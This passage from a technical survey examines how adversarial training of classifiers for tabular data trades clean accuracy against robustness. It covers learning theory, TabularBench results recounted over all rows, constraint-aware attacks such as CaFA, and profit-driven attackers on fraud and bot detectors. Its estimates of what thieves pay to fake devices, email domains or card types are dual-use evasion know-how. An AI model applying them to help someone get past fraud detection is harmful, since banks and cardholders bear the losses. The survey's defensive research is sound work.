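| 100 | 98% | 81% |
| 400 | 99.6% | 91% |
| 1,600 | 99.8% | 93% |

The lender reaches 91 percent clean accuracy with 25 rows but needs 400 to reach 91 percent robust accuracy. Random errors in the 900 weights partly cancel out on ordinary rows, while an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

The distribution of Schmidt and colleagues, in which one row is enough for accuracy but not for robustness, imposes such a gap on every learner. Each of its $d$ columns has a centre of size about 1, and the spread within a class grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The number of rows $n$ needed for robustness to shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ per column satisfies

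$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the budget quadruples the required rows, and quadrupling the number of columns doubles them.

In the proof, the attacker subtracts the learner's best estimate of the class centre from good rows and adds it to bad ones. Good and bad rows then look the same to anyone who knows only the training table. When training rows are few and noisy, the best estimate is close to zero in every column, so the attacker has enough budget to cancel it. As rows are added, the estimate grows until it exceeds the budget in some columns.

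The result matters most for wide tables. The upper bound covers budgets up to one quarter, so for a Lending Club table with 47 columns, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is at most 0.43. Because the formula's constants are unspecified, it doesn't establish a gap for a table that narrow.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a table of yes/no columns, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, in which an attacker can shift each value by less than 1. Rounding every value to the nearest valid one undoes the attack, and a single training row is again enough. Rounding offers little protection against an applicant who can change a "no" to a "yes".

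The additional rows don't have to be labelled. For the same bell-curve model, Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does, although their guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled rows as it would labelled ones. In practice the ratio can be much lower. When they added 531,000 unlabelled photographs of house numbers to 73,000 labelled ones, robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels for the added photographs raised it by at most one more point.

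### When more rows widen the gap

More data doesn't always bring an adversarially trained model closer to an ordinary one. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies linear classifiers whose weights must lie between $-1$ and 1. The loss is the negative of the margin, which measures how strongly the classifier favours the correct label.

Take a single column with its class centres at $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary training gives the column a weight of 1 or $-1$, depending on the sign of its average in the training rows. Adversarial training does the same only if this average is larger than the attacker's budget, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. The gap in clean loss between the two models is then:

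| Training rows | Budget 0.9 | Budget 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With a budget of 0.9, the column is strong enough to be useful under attack, but a small table has too few rows to show this reliably. As the table grows, the gap first widens because ordinary training learns to use the column from fewer rows, then shrinks as adversarial training learns to use it too. With a budget of 1.1, the column is useless under attack. In a small table it sometimes looks stronger than it is by chance, so adversarial training keeps it and gains clean accuracy. With a large table, adversarial training no longer makes this mistake, and clean accuracy falls by the full forced loss.

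With the lender's 900 columns and a budget of 0.05, Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that the gap in this loss keeps growing as rows are added, until the table has at least 150 rows.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) asks instead whether more rows can harm the adversarially trained model's clean performance. Min, Chen and Karbasi prove that this happens when the budget is larger than the strength of every column, and they prove it for the error rate itself in a two-dimensional problem. They also describe a range of budgets slightly below a column's strength in which clean loss falls, rises and falls again as rows are added. That pattern doesn't follow from their definitions. When a column's average is below the budget, a weight of zero minimises the training loss. If the column gets that weight in those cases, clean loss falls steadily as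 rows are added, for any budget below the column's strength.

### What 2026 theory adds

Two recent results show that robust learning does not always need more rows than ordinary learning when the comparison includes the hardest distributions. Both use the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of rows that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is the number of columns plus one.

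*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that when a family contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of rows needed for a given robust error grows in proportion to the family's VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker can make. Ordinary learning has the same worst-case rate. Since clean error is never higher than robust error, a large enough table makes both small.

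This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Their distribution is so easy that an ordinary learner needs only one row, and the worst-case rate allows a number of rows proportional to $d$, which is far more than $\sqrt{d}$.

Both proofs use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the table and takes a majority vote. In the version by Hanneke and Shaeiri, each part includes any given row with probability one half, and each classifier is trained adversarially on its part. A classifier must be right about the whole reach of every row in its part, so it can fail only on rows that its part left out. A counting argument shows that a majority can rarely fail on a row in this way. If one removes each row in turn and trains on the rest, the number of removed rows that the vote gets wrong is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however long the table is.

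The constant is large. For linear classifiers on 47 columns, the limit is 2,880 errors, so the guarantee reaches an average robust error of 5 percent only at 57,600 rows. Still, the result distinguishes a shortage of data from a poor method, because for some families a single adversarially trained classifier can fail however many rows it has. Montasser shows that learning can also fail on any amount of data when too few classifiers vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this kind of voting improves adversarial training in practice.

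### Tables with few fraud cases

A table with many rows may still contain little information about fraud. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 rows in a bank's table are frauds, and the table's columns resemble the lender's 900. The bank can estimate the honest centre precisely but must estimate the fraud centre from only 50 rows. Its learned weights are about as accurate as those from 200 rows split equally between the classes. With the boundary at the midpoint, robust accuracy averaged over the two classes is about 88 percent, compared with 93 percent for 10,000 balanced rows.

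Adversarial training can turn the 50 frauds into thousands of altered rows, but those rows only cover what attackers could do with the same 50 cases. The model still has to extrapolate to all other cases. Synthetic rows, which Simonetto tried on real tables, can't replace new frauds either if the generator learned from the same 50.

Robust self-training is less promising here than on images, where the classes were balanced. If 0.5 percent of a million unlabelled payments are fraudulent, there are 5,000 frauds and 995,000 honest payments. Even if the first classifier catches every fraud and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest payments, it labels 9,950 honest payments as fraud, so two thirds of its fraud labels are wrong. Investigating a few hundred well-chosen payments may help more than adding a million automatic labels, though choosing them is a separate problem.

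There is little direct evidence on tables. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and found that most experiments used only images.

### Reading the learning curves

A bank usually can't get ten times as many rows to see whether the loss disappears, but it can train on fewer. It can train an ordinary and an adversarial model on an eighth of its training rows, then on a quarter, half and all of them, and compare the two models' clean accuracy on the same held-out rows each time. In a similar experiment on images, Schmidt and colleagues made each training set contain all the smaller ones and chose the best settings separately for each size. Each subset of a fraud table should also have the same share of frauds.

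If the gap shrinks as the training table grows, at least part of the loss comes from the table's small size. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap shrink with more training data on CIFAR-10. A forced loss leaves a gap that levels off above zero, which would be at about 5 points for the lender with the audited credit file.

A growing gap is harder to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' example, the gap grows until the table has 25 rows under both budgets, although the loss is temporary under one budget and permanent under the other. The curves separate only at larger sizes. The ordinary model's curve can't be used to judge when the test has enough rows, because on the house-number photographs clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

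A gap that levels off doesn't prove that the loss is forced, since a poor training method can produce the same curve. The frontier calculated from conflicting rows can help distinguish the two causes. If the method seems to be the cause, robust self-training or a vote among adversarially trained models would be worth trying.

Small fraud tables make all these comparisons noisy. With 100 held-out frauds, the measured share of frauds caught has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a gap of 2 points may be chance. Repeating the experiment with different random splits helps but doesn't add frauds. Extrapolating the curves is also risky. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for ordinary classifiers on public tables, shows that accuracy gets worse with more rows, or improves at an irregular pace, more often than earlier work had suggested. Rescaling the columns smoothed some of these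 curves, so the bank should rule out a scaling problem before attributing lost accuracy to the attacker or the size of its table.

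## TabularBench and measured results on five real tables

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports the broadest measurements of this tradeoff on tables. Its authors trained more than 200 neural networks on five tables, many of the networks adversarially, and attacked all the networks in the same way. In their main results, greater robustness often comes with no loss of accuracy, and sometimes with a gain. Most of those gains come from the way they count accuracy. When all rows are counted, accuracy falls on some tables but not on others.

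### Five tables and one attack

| Table | Class the attacker wants to disguise | Rows | Columns | Constraints | Share of that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | malicious connections | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Credit | loans that will not be repaid | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Malware | malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | about half |
| Phishing | fraudulent web addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
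| Intensive care | patients who will die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 9% |

The credit table is a version of the Lending Club table. Splitting its categories into yes/no columns gives a network 47 inputs.

Simonetto and colleagues used five neural networks designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network weigh columns differently from row to row. RLN adjusts the penalty on each connection so that few connections remain, STG learns to switch columns off, and VIME is trained by filling in hidden values. Unlike the pretrained models in a later section, none of the five was first trained on other tables. On the credit table, they rank loans almost as well as XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

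The attack, called CAA, combines a quick search that follows the network's gradients with a slower one that tries many variants and keeps the most promising. Both search for rows that satisfy the table's integrity constraints and lie within a fixed distance of the original row. This distance does not account for how much money each change would cost an attacker.

Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows of the class an attacker would want to disguise. If the attack produces an invalid row, they restore the original and count the attack as a failure. Their clean accuracy is therefore the share of bad loans, botnet connections or phishing addresses that a network detects, and robust accuracy is the share it still detects under attack. Neither figure includes false alarms.

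### The credit table, counted over all rows

On the credit table, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's published clean accuracy from 69.5 to 73.9 percent and its robust accuracy from 7.9 to 70.3 percent. But its accuracy over all rows, reported in the appendix, fell from 63.3 to 59.0 percent. Out of 1,000 applications, 201 of them bad, the ordinary network rejects about 140 bad ones and 306 good ones, while the adversarially trained network rejects about 8 more bad ones and 51 more good ones.

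So both published figures can rise because a network refuses more loan applicants, and both would reach 100 percent if it refused all of them.

The next table adds the good loans. Its last column assumes that every bad applicant attacks and no good applicant does.

| Network | Training | Bad loans refused | Bad loans refused under attack | Good loans approved | Clean accuracy, all rows | Robust accuracy, all rows |
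|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | ordinary | 69.5% | 7.9% | 62% | 63.3% | 50.8% |
| TabTransformer | adversarial | 73.9% | 70.3% | 55% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| RLN | ordinary | 68.3% | 0.0% | 63% | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| RLN | adversarial | 69.5% | 63.0% | 61% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| VIME | ordinary | 67.0% | 2.4% | 64% | 64.5% | 51.5% |
| VIME | adversarial | 65.5% | 10.4% | 65% | 65.1% | 54.0% |
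| STG | ordinary | 66.4% | 53.6% | 64% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| STG | adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 94% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| TabNet | ordinary | 67.4% | 0.4% | 65% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| TabNet | adversarial | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

For TabTransformer and RLN, the trade-off is visible here but not in the published figures. RLN loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy and gains about 11 points of robust accuracy. VIME's published clean accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.5 percent, but its accuracy over all rows rose slightly because it approved more good loans. Its robustness hardly improved.

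TabNet's two zeros come from a network that approves every loan. Measured over all rows, this network has the highest clean and robust accuracy in the table, because 80 percent of borrowers repay. STG also moved most of the way towards approving every loan, which is the main reason its published robust accuracy fell from 53.6 to 12.1 percent. The attack overturns about a fifth of STG's correct refusals with either kind of training.

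Class imbalance makes approving everyone look good, but it doesn't by itself explain why TabNet ended up doing so. On the intensive-care table, where only 9 percent of patients die, adversarially trained TabNet predicted the rarer outcome, death, for nearly everyone, and its accuracy over all rows was 10.4 percent. On the credit table, the collapsed network still gives a random bad loan a higher estimated risk than a random good one 66 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent before the collapse. A lender could therefore recover some of the network's usefulness by refusing loans at a lower estimated risk.

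Weighting the two classes equally gives a fairer comparison, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 50 percent. On this measure, TabTransformer's clean accuracy falls from 65.8 to 64.5 percent, while its robust accuracy rises from 34.8 to 62.8 percent. RLN's clean accuracy falls from 65.7 to 65.2 percent, and its robust accuracy rises from 31.5 to 62.1 percent. The best clean accuracy of any network in the table is 66.0 percent, for ordinary TabNet. At this attack budget, a lender can therefore get most of the available robustness by giving up about one point of clean accuracy.

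A loss this small may be avoidable. Nobody has calculated the frontier for this table and attacker, and the difference could come from chance in training. Simonetto and colleagues repeated their evaluations with five random seeds, but every clean score was identical across seeds. The repeats therefore appear to measure chance in the attack on a single trained network, not variation between training runs.

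### The other four tables

On the botnet table, robustness comes with almost no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training raised the share of botnet connections that VIME detects under attack from 40.8 to 94.0 percent. Without an attack, VIME detected 95.1 percent with either kind of training, and adversarial training did not increase its false alarms. RLN's detection rate without an attack fell from 97.8 to 97.3 percent, a difference of only two of the roughly 400 botnet connections in the test data. TabTransformer and STG withstood the attack even with ordinary training.

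The attack almost never succeeded against networks trained on the malware table, with or without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues called these networks completely robust and left them out of the later experiments. They note that the table is hard to attack because it has 24,222 columns and each constraint involves most of them. A stronger attack might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

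On the intensive care table, adversarial training lowered TabTransformer's accuracy over all rows by 1.6 points and raised the share of dying patients it identified under attack from 45.9 to 65.1 percent. The main results give STG without adversarial training a robust accuracy of 50.3 percent on this table. That is probably a copying error, because VIME has the same figure and the appendix gives 63.8 percent for STG. If the appendix is right, adversarial training reduced STG's robust accuracy by about 19 points rather than 5.

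The phishing table has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate sites and shows the clearest trade-off. The robust accuracies below assume that attackers modify every phishing site and no legitimate ones.

| Network and training | Legitimate sites flagged | Clean accuracy, all rows | Robust accuracy, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, ordinary | 6% | 94.5% | 53% |
| VIME, adversarial | 8% | 92.5% | 81% |
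| STG, adversarial | 22% | 86.2% | 84% |
| TabNet, adversarial | 59% | 70.0% | 66% |

VIME's clean accuracy is 2 points lower than RLN's, but its robust accuracy is 28 points higher. Compared with VIME, STG loses another 6 points of clean accuracy and gains only about 3 points of robust accuracy. TabNet is the best of the four by the published measure because it catches 99.5 percent of phishing sites without an attack and 91.8 percent under one, but it does so by flagging most legitimate sites too.

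Simonetto and colleagues set up an online leaderboard that accepts new models, so their 2024 scores are a starting point and no longer show the best available defences. A 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard ranks the STG networks for the botnet table by robust accuracy. The top one catches 98.3 percent of botnet connections under attack, but its accuracy over all rows is 43.6 percent. It flags about 31,500 of the 55,000 test connections to catch 400 botnet connections. With ordinary training on real rows alone, STG catches 388 with about 7 false alarms. Because a model with so many false alarms can rank first, it makes sense to check false alarms first when choosing a model from such a ranking.

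### Why clean and robust accuracy seem to rise together

Across the networks trained on the credit table, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy was 0.15 with ordinary training and 0.76 with adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness become aligned when training includes attacks.

Much of this alignment follows from counting only bad loans. A network can't catch more bad loans under attack than without one. If training makes the attack largely ineffective, every network catches nearly the same share of bad loans with or without the attack, and networks that readily refuse loans catch a high share in both cases. With ordinary training, most of the networks catch almost no bad loans under attack, whatever their clean score, so the two scores have little correlation.

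The correlation of 0.76 covers 29 adversarially trained networks and excludes six TabNets that predict the same class for every loan. Two of the 29 correctly classify fewer than a sixth of bad loans. Without those two, the correlation falls to 0.56.

A better measure of clean performance here is how often a network ranks a random bad loan above a random good one, because this doesn't depend on how readily the network refuses loans. For the remaining 27 networks, the correlation between this measure and robust accuracy is −0.37. With so few networks, a correlation of that size could be due to chance, but the credit results give no good reason to expect that a network better at telling good loans from bad will also be more robust.

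### What synthetic rows did

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to improve the networks by adding synthetic rows to the training data, using six methods to generate them. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train one network to generate rows and another to tell them from real ones. TVAE compresses rows and learns to rebuild them, and GOGGLE learns which columns depend on which. Cutmix, which needs no training, combines half the columns of one row with the remaining columns of another row that has the same label. Each training batch was half real and half synthetic, and all test rows were real.

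In TabularBench, CTGAN gave the best clean accuracy on every table, and no source of synthetic data was consistently best for robustness. With adversarial training, at least one source improved robust accuracy in 16 of 20 combinations of network and table. Cutmix, the simplest source, was the best choice in 7.

CTGAN's advantage on clean data again comes mostly from the networks flagging more rows. With ordinary training, CTGAN made all five networks worse at ranking bad rows above good ones on the credit, phishing and intensive-care tables. None of the six sources of synthetic rows improved any network's ranking on the credit or phishing tables, as expected, since the synthetic rows come from the same training data.

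Synthetic rows sometimes improved robustness substantially. When adversarial training included rows from TVAE, the share of bad loans that VIME refused under attack rose from 10.4 to 66.1 percent. VIME approved slightly fewer good loans, 61 percent instead of 65. With both classes weighted equally, its robust accuracy rose by 26 points and its clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. VIME's poor result with real rows alone was therefore due to the training, not to a limit of the network or the table. A plausible explanation is that synthetic rows gave the simulated attacker more starting points, so the network learned to resist attacks in more places.

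But the same method can also do harm. Rows from GOGGLE halved the share of bad loans that adversarially trained RLN refused under attack, from 63.0 to 32.0 percent, although RLN's clean results barely changed. On the phishing table, synthetic rows improved TabNet in a way that the published measure misses:

| Adversarially trained TabNet | Phishing sites caught under attack | Legitimate sites flagged | Clean accuracy, all rows | Robust accuracy, all rows |
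|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows only | 91.8% | 59% | 70.0% | 66% |
| With rows from CTGAN | 89.9% | 20% | 85.3% | 85% |

Simonetto and colleagues list this as a case where synthetic rows did not help, because the network caught slightly fewer phishing sites under attack. But over all rows, both accuracies rose by more than 15 points, and the network reached about the same robust accuracy as STG.

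TabularBench also investigated why some networks collapsed when trained with WGAN's rows. The distributions of the main columns and the labels looked normal, and a detector could not distinguish WGAN's rows from those of TableGAN, which had caused no collapse. Since the synthetic data had no obvious defect, a bank can't rely on inspecting such rows to predict whether they will help. It has to train with them and count both kinds of error.

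### Attacks that ignore the constraints

An attack that ignores integrity constraints makes a classifier look too robust if the evaluator discards the invalid rows, because most attempts then fail regardless of the classifier. If the evaluator counts those rows as successes, the classifier looks too weak.

Simonetto and colleagues also ran an unconstrained attack for comparison and discarded the invalid rows. On the credit table, this attack did not noticeably lower any network's score, although the constrained attack reduced several to almost zero. On the phishing table, a bank relying on the unconstrained attack would choose the wrong defence. Under that attack, RLN with ordinary training and Cutmix rows caught 92.6 percent of phishing sites, while adversarially trained STG caught 90.3 percent. Under the constrained attack, RLN caught 8.6 percent and STG caught 90.0 percent.

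The same effect appears in a test of AURORA, a tool that rates a classifier's robustness from 0 to 100. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* applies it to a network-traffic classifier built from decision trees. The classifier uses four columns and labels 99.3 percent of the unaltered rows correctly. AURORA averages three kinds of damage (predictions forced to a chosen label, predictions changed at all, and accuracy lost) and subtracts the average from 100. It gives little weight to changed predictions when the altered rows are implausibly far from the originals.

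| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the constraints | 65 | 13 |
| Ignoring the constraints | 83 | 73 |

One unconstrained attack changed 82 percent of the predictions, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into yes/no columns, and AURORA's discount cut the 82 percent to 0.12 percent. The strongest constrained attack reduced accuracy to 11.3 percent with plausible rows. The average of 65 is also too generous, because it includes an attack that never changed a prediction. A real attacker would choose a method that works, so 13 is the better guide.

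### Learning the constraints from data

To respect a table's constraints, an attack needs a list of them. Experts have written such lists for some tables, but many tables have none. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2024) learns the constraints from the table itself, using a method from database research.

They look for denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values in a pair of rows. For two loans with amounts $L$ and $L'$, rates $R$ and $R'$, terms $T$ and $T'$, and instalments $I$ and $I'$, one such constraint is

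$$\neg\,\big(R = R' \;\wedge\; T = T' \;\wedge\; L > L' \;\wedge\; I < I'\big).$$

If two loans have the same rate and term, the larger one can't have the smaller instalment. Suppose an attacker changes the term of a 10,000 loan from 36 to 60 months but leaves the instalment at 332. If the training table contains a 12,000 loan at the same rate over 60 months, with an instalment of 267, the altered row violates the constraint. The method can detect this without the instalment formula.

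Ben-Tov and colleagues accept a constraint even if up to 1 percent of the training data violate it, because real tables contain errors. They then rank the constraints, favouring those that are short and well supported by the data, and keep the highest-ranked. Their attack makes small changes to as few columns of a row as possible, then uses a solver to repair the row if it violates any constraints.

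A good set of constraints accepts real rows and rejects impossible ones. One test of this used a table of bank customers for which earlier researchers had written four reliable rules. For example, a customer the bank had never contacted before can't have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. The test measured how many rows each set rejected when the rows were made to break these rules.

| Set of constraints | Number | Real rows accepted | Broken rows rejected |
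|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (Valiant's algorithm) | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set is a compromise that wrongly rejects about one real customer in eight and misses a quarter of the broken rows. On Adult, a census table used to predict whether a person has a high income, the corresponding set rejects 15 percent of real rows.

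Earlier work that used the older method concluded that constraints protect classifiers, because attacks that respected them succeeded at most 60 percent of the time on a phishing table. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6 percent on the same kind of table with constraints from the same method, so much of the apparent protection came from weak attacks.

They also checked whether rows that satisfy learned constraints correspond to anything real. They took 11 actual phishing pages and tried to edit each by hand to match its altered row, which worked for up to about 55 percent of them. The learned constraints did not raise that share above what the attack achieved by changing as few columns as possible, because they missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. Where experts can supply the rules, as they can for loan instalments, a bank should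 prefer those rules and use learned ones to fill gaps.

### Newer comparisons of models

The studies that followed TabularBench mostly compare attacks or kinds of model, and cover defences less. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four models and eleven tables. It measured how often each attack succeeded, how many columns the attack changed, how far it moved a row, and whether the result was an outlier. On Adult, TabTransformer withstood larger changes than logistic regression, a linear model, although both had a clean accuracy of about 83 percent. On a table of electricity prices, almost every attack succeeded against almost every model.

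The Adult result agrees with TabularBench's finding that models of similar clean accuracy can differ in robustness. But the five attacks come from image research, and He and colleagues don't require altered rows to satisfy relations between columns. The attacks' success rates may therefore count rows that a lender or network operator would reject.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026) uses CaFA to test whether another kind of model, the kernel machine, is more robust even without adversarial training. A kernel machine labels a new row by comparing it with the training rows and giving more influence to similar ones. The study tests a standard version, kernel ridge regression, and the recursive feature machine, which also learns which columns matter for the comparison. The next table gives accuracies for an attacker who can shift each numeric column by 3 percent of its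 range. The accuracies under attack cover only rows that satisfy the learned constraints.

| Table | Accuracy | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | clean | 94.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Phishing | under attack | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Bank customers | clean | 87.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Bank customers | under attack | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
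| Adult | clean | 84.3% | 72.4% | 80.8% |
| Adult | under attack | 61.3% | 45.4% | 33.7% |

The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank tables, and less robust on Adult. At this budget, however, the recursive feature machine is more robust than the network on phishing but less robust on bank customers, while the reverse is true of kernel ridge regression.

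The phishing result is the more convincing of the two wins. The recursive feature machine beats the network by 18 points under attack and is also slightly more accurate on unaltered rows. On the bank table, about 88 percent of customers declined the offer, so a model that always predicts "no" would be nearly as accurate as kernel ridge regression, and no attack could change its predictions. Without knowing the share of buyers each model identifies, we can't tell whether kernel ridge regression resists the attack or just rarely predicts "yes".

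On Adult, kernel ridge regression is less accurate on unaltered rows than always predicting a low income, which would be right about 75 percent of the time. This may be a sign of poor tuning. The recursive feature machine is 80.8 percent accurate on unaltered rows, so poor tuning does not explain why it loses more than half of that accuracy under attack.

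## Fraud and bot detection when changing a column costs money

TabularBench limits how far attackers can move a row, but a thief with a stolen card has to pay for most changes. Kireev and colleagues put prices on those changes, based partly on darknet markets. One of their tables, IEEE-CIS, holds about 600,000 payments labelled as fraudulent or honest. They estimate that a thief can fake the type of device for 10 cents, change the email domain for 20 cents and switch to another type of payment card for 20 dollars. The cost $c(x,x')$ of an altered row is the sum of the prices of its changes.

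### Fixed budgets and profit targets

A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget $\varepsilon$ for every row, so an altered row $x'$ must satisfy $c(x,x') \le \varepsilon$, as in the definition of reach.

A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain $g(x)$ from a successful attack, such as the amount of the payment. The utility is the gain minus the cost, and this attacker acts only if it reaches a target $\tau$:

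$$g(x) - c(x,x') \ge \tau, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau .$$

The budget therefore varies from row to row, and the attacker's reach is larger for more valuable rows.

Suppose a thief wants to make two payments, of $200 and $2,000, and the detector will pass each one only if the thief switches to another type of card.

| Attacker | Budget for the 200-dollar payment | Budget for the 2,000-dollar payment | Payments that get through |
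|---|---|---|---|
| Spends at most 10 dollars | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Wants a profit of at least 190 dollars | 10 | 1,810 | the larger one |
| Wants a profit of at least 500 dollars | none | 1,500 | the larger one |
| Wants only to break even | 200 | 2,000 | both |

A bank that has trained its detector to withstand 10 dollars' worth of changes stops one of the second attacker's two payments but still loses 2,000 of the 2,200 dollars at stake.

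A profit motive can also make attackers much weaker. Kireev and colleagues used a table of about 3,400 human and bot Twitter accounts and assumed that bot owners can buy likes and retweets at 2.5 cents each. With a budget of 1,000 dollars per account, their attack overturned 80 percent of correct labels, averaged over three kinds of model. When they valued each follower at one dollar and ruled out attacks that would lose money, the success rate fell to 22 percent. On IEEE-CIS, ruling out unprofitable attacks gave almost the same success rate as a 30-dollar budget, probably because most payments are worth more than the 20.30 dollars that all three changes cost together.

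### How prices limit the loss of accuracy

Suppose 100 payments differ only in the sender's email address. A thief can get a webmail address for a few cents, but an address from one internet provider requires a 50-dollar subscription.

| Address | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Free webmail | 20 | 40 |
| Internet provider | 35 | 5 |

The most accurate classifier refuses the webmail payments and approves the others, classifying 75 of the 100 correctly. Thieves with less than 50 dollars to spend can't switch to another type of address, so clean and robust accuracy are both 75 percent. If every thief can spend 50 dollars, the 40 with webmail addresses can all switch, and the classifier's robust accuracy falls to 35 percent. The bank can then get the highest robust accuracy by approving every payment, which gives it a clean and robust accuracy of 55 percent. Maximizing robust accuracy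 therefore lowers clean accuracy by 20 points if thieves can spend 50 dollars, but doesn't lower it if they can spend only 49.

If 30 of the 40 webmail frauds are for less than 50 dollars, buying the expensive address is worthwhile for only the other 10 thieves. The original classifier then classifies 65 payments correctly under attack, so the bank should keep using the address. An attacker model that treats all address changes alike would lead the bank to give up this column unnecessarily.

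Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) saw such steps on IEEE-CIS in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. They trained a neural network for each of several attack budgets and attacked it with that same budget. Accuracy dropped steeply for budgets under a dollar, which cover the cheapest addresses, then stayed level, and fell again once the attacker could afford the more expensive ones.

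### A model that nobody can attack

Kireev and colleagues judge a defence by comparing it with two simple models. One is an ordinarily trained model with no defence. For the other, they replace every column the attacker can change with zeros, both in training and in use. No attack within their assumptions can affect this masked model, so its clean and robust accuracy are the same.

| Table | Columns the attacker can change | Undefended model, clean accuracy | Masked model, clean and robust accuracy | Random guessing |
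|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | account age, likes, retweets and similar | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 3 | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home Credit loans | 28 of 33 | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

A defence is worth using only if it is more accurate than the masked model and more robust than the undefended one. On the Twitter table, masking lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues tested no other defence there. Complete protection lowers accuracy by 7 points on IEEE-CIS and by 12 on Home Credit, a table of about 300,000 loan applications.

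If thieves can afford every change, masking is also the best possible defence, for the same reason as normalising. A thief can then make a payment look like any other that matches it in the columns thieves can't change, so a classifier gains no robust accuracy by treating such payments differently. A defence can do better than masking only when some changes are too expensive, because thieves can then imitate fewer payments and the minimum robust error is lower.

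### Training for the right or the wrong attacker

Finding one good attack can take seconds, which is too slow for adversarial training on large tables. Kireev and colleagues therefore train against an approximation. They turn each category into its own column, let the attacker use fractions of categories, and price every change to an original column at the cost of its cheapest change. This covers every change the attacker can afford, but it also includes some they can't, because the 50-dollar email address would count as costing only a few cents.

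The training worked when the real attacker matched the one the defender had assumed. A cost-bounded attacker could profit only by spending more than the defender had planned for. On IEEE-CIS, a utility-bounded attacker succeeded only when aiming for less profit than the defender had assumed. On Home Credit, training against attackers who want a million dollars from a loan reduced the success rate by 40 percent without affecting clean accuracy, but training for lower profit targets did not fully stop attackers.

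Kireev and colleagues then tested each defence against the other attacker. Training for a utility-bounded attacker improved robustness to a cost-bounded one on both tables. Training for a cost-bounded attacker also improved robustness to a utility-bounded one on IEEE-CIS, but training for a budget of 30 dollars reduced accuracy so much that the masked model was preferable. An attacker with 30 dollars can afford all three changes, so no defence could have been more robust than the best masked model.

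On Home Credit, training against attackers with a fixed budget gave little protection against attackers who want a profit, and training with a budget of 4,000 dollars increased their profits. A likely reason is that the training assumed budgets of at most 10,000 dollars, whereas the attacker gains the entire loan, often several hundred thousand dollars. Such an attacker can afford to manipulate a credit score. Kireev and colleagues model this as paying 10,000 dollars to share the account of someone with a perfect score of 1, which moves the applicant's score halfway to 1. One payment raises a score of 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.875.

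They recommend training for the utility-bounded attacker when the bank doesn't know which kind it faces. At the same clean accuracy, this consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than training for fixed budgets did, while neither defence was better overall against attackers with fixed budgets. The bank doesn't need exact prices. If it underestimates them, its model still withstands the real attacker, but it may lose accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

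The follow-up study sets a separate price for each change. For example, in the simulated purchases, a thief can change the city of a purchase by travelling there at 10 cents a kilometre. The study reports clean and robust accuracy for TabNet, one of the networks in TabularBench, on tables with equal numbers of honest and fraudulent rows.

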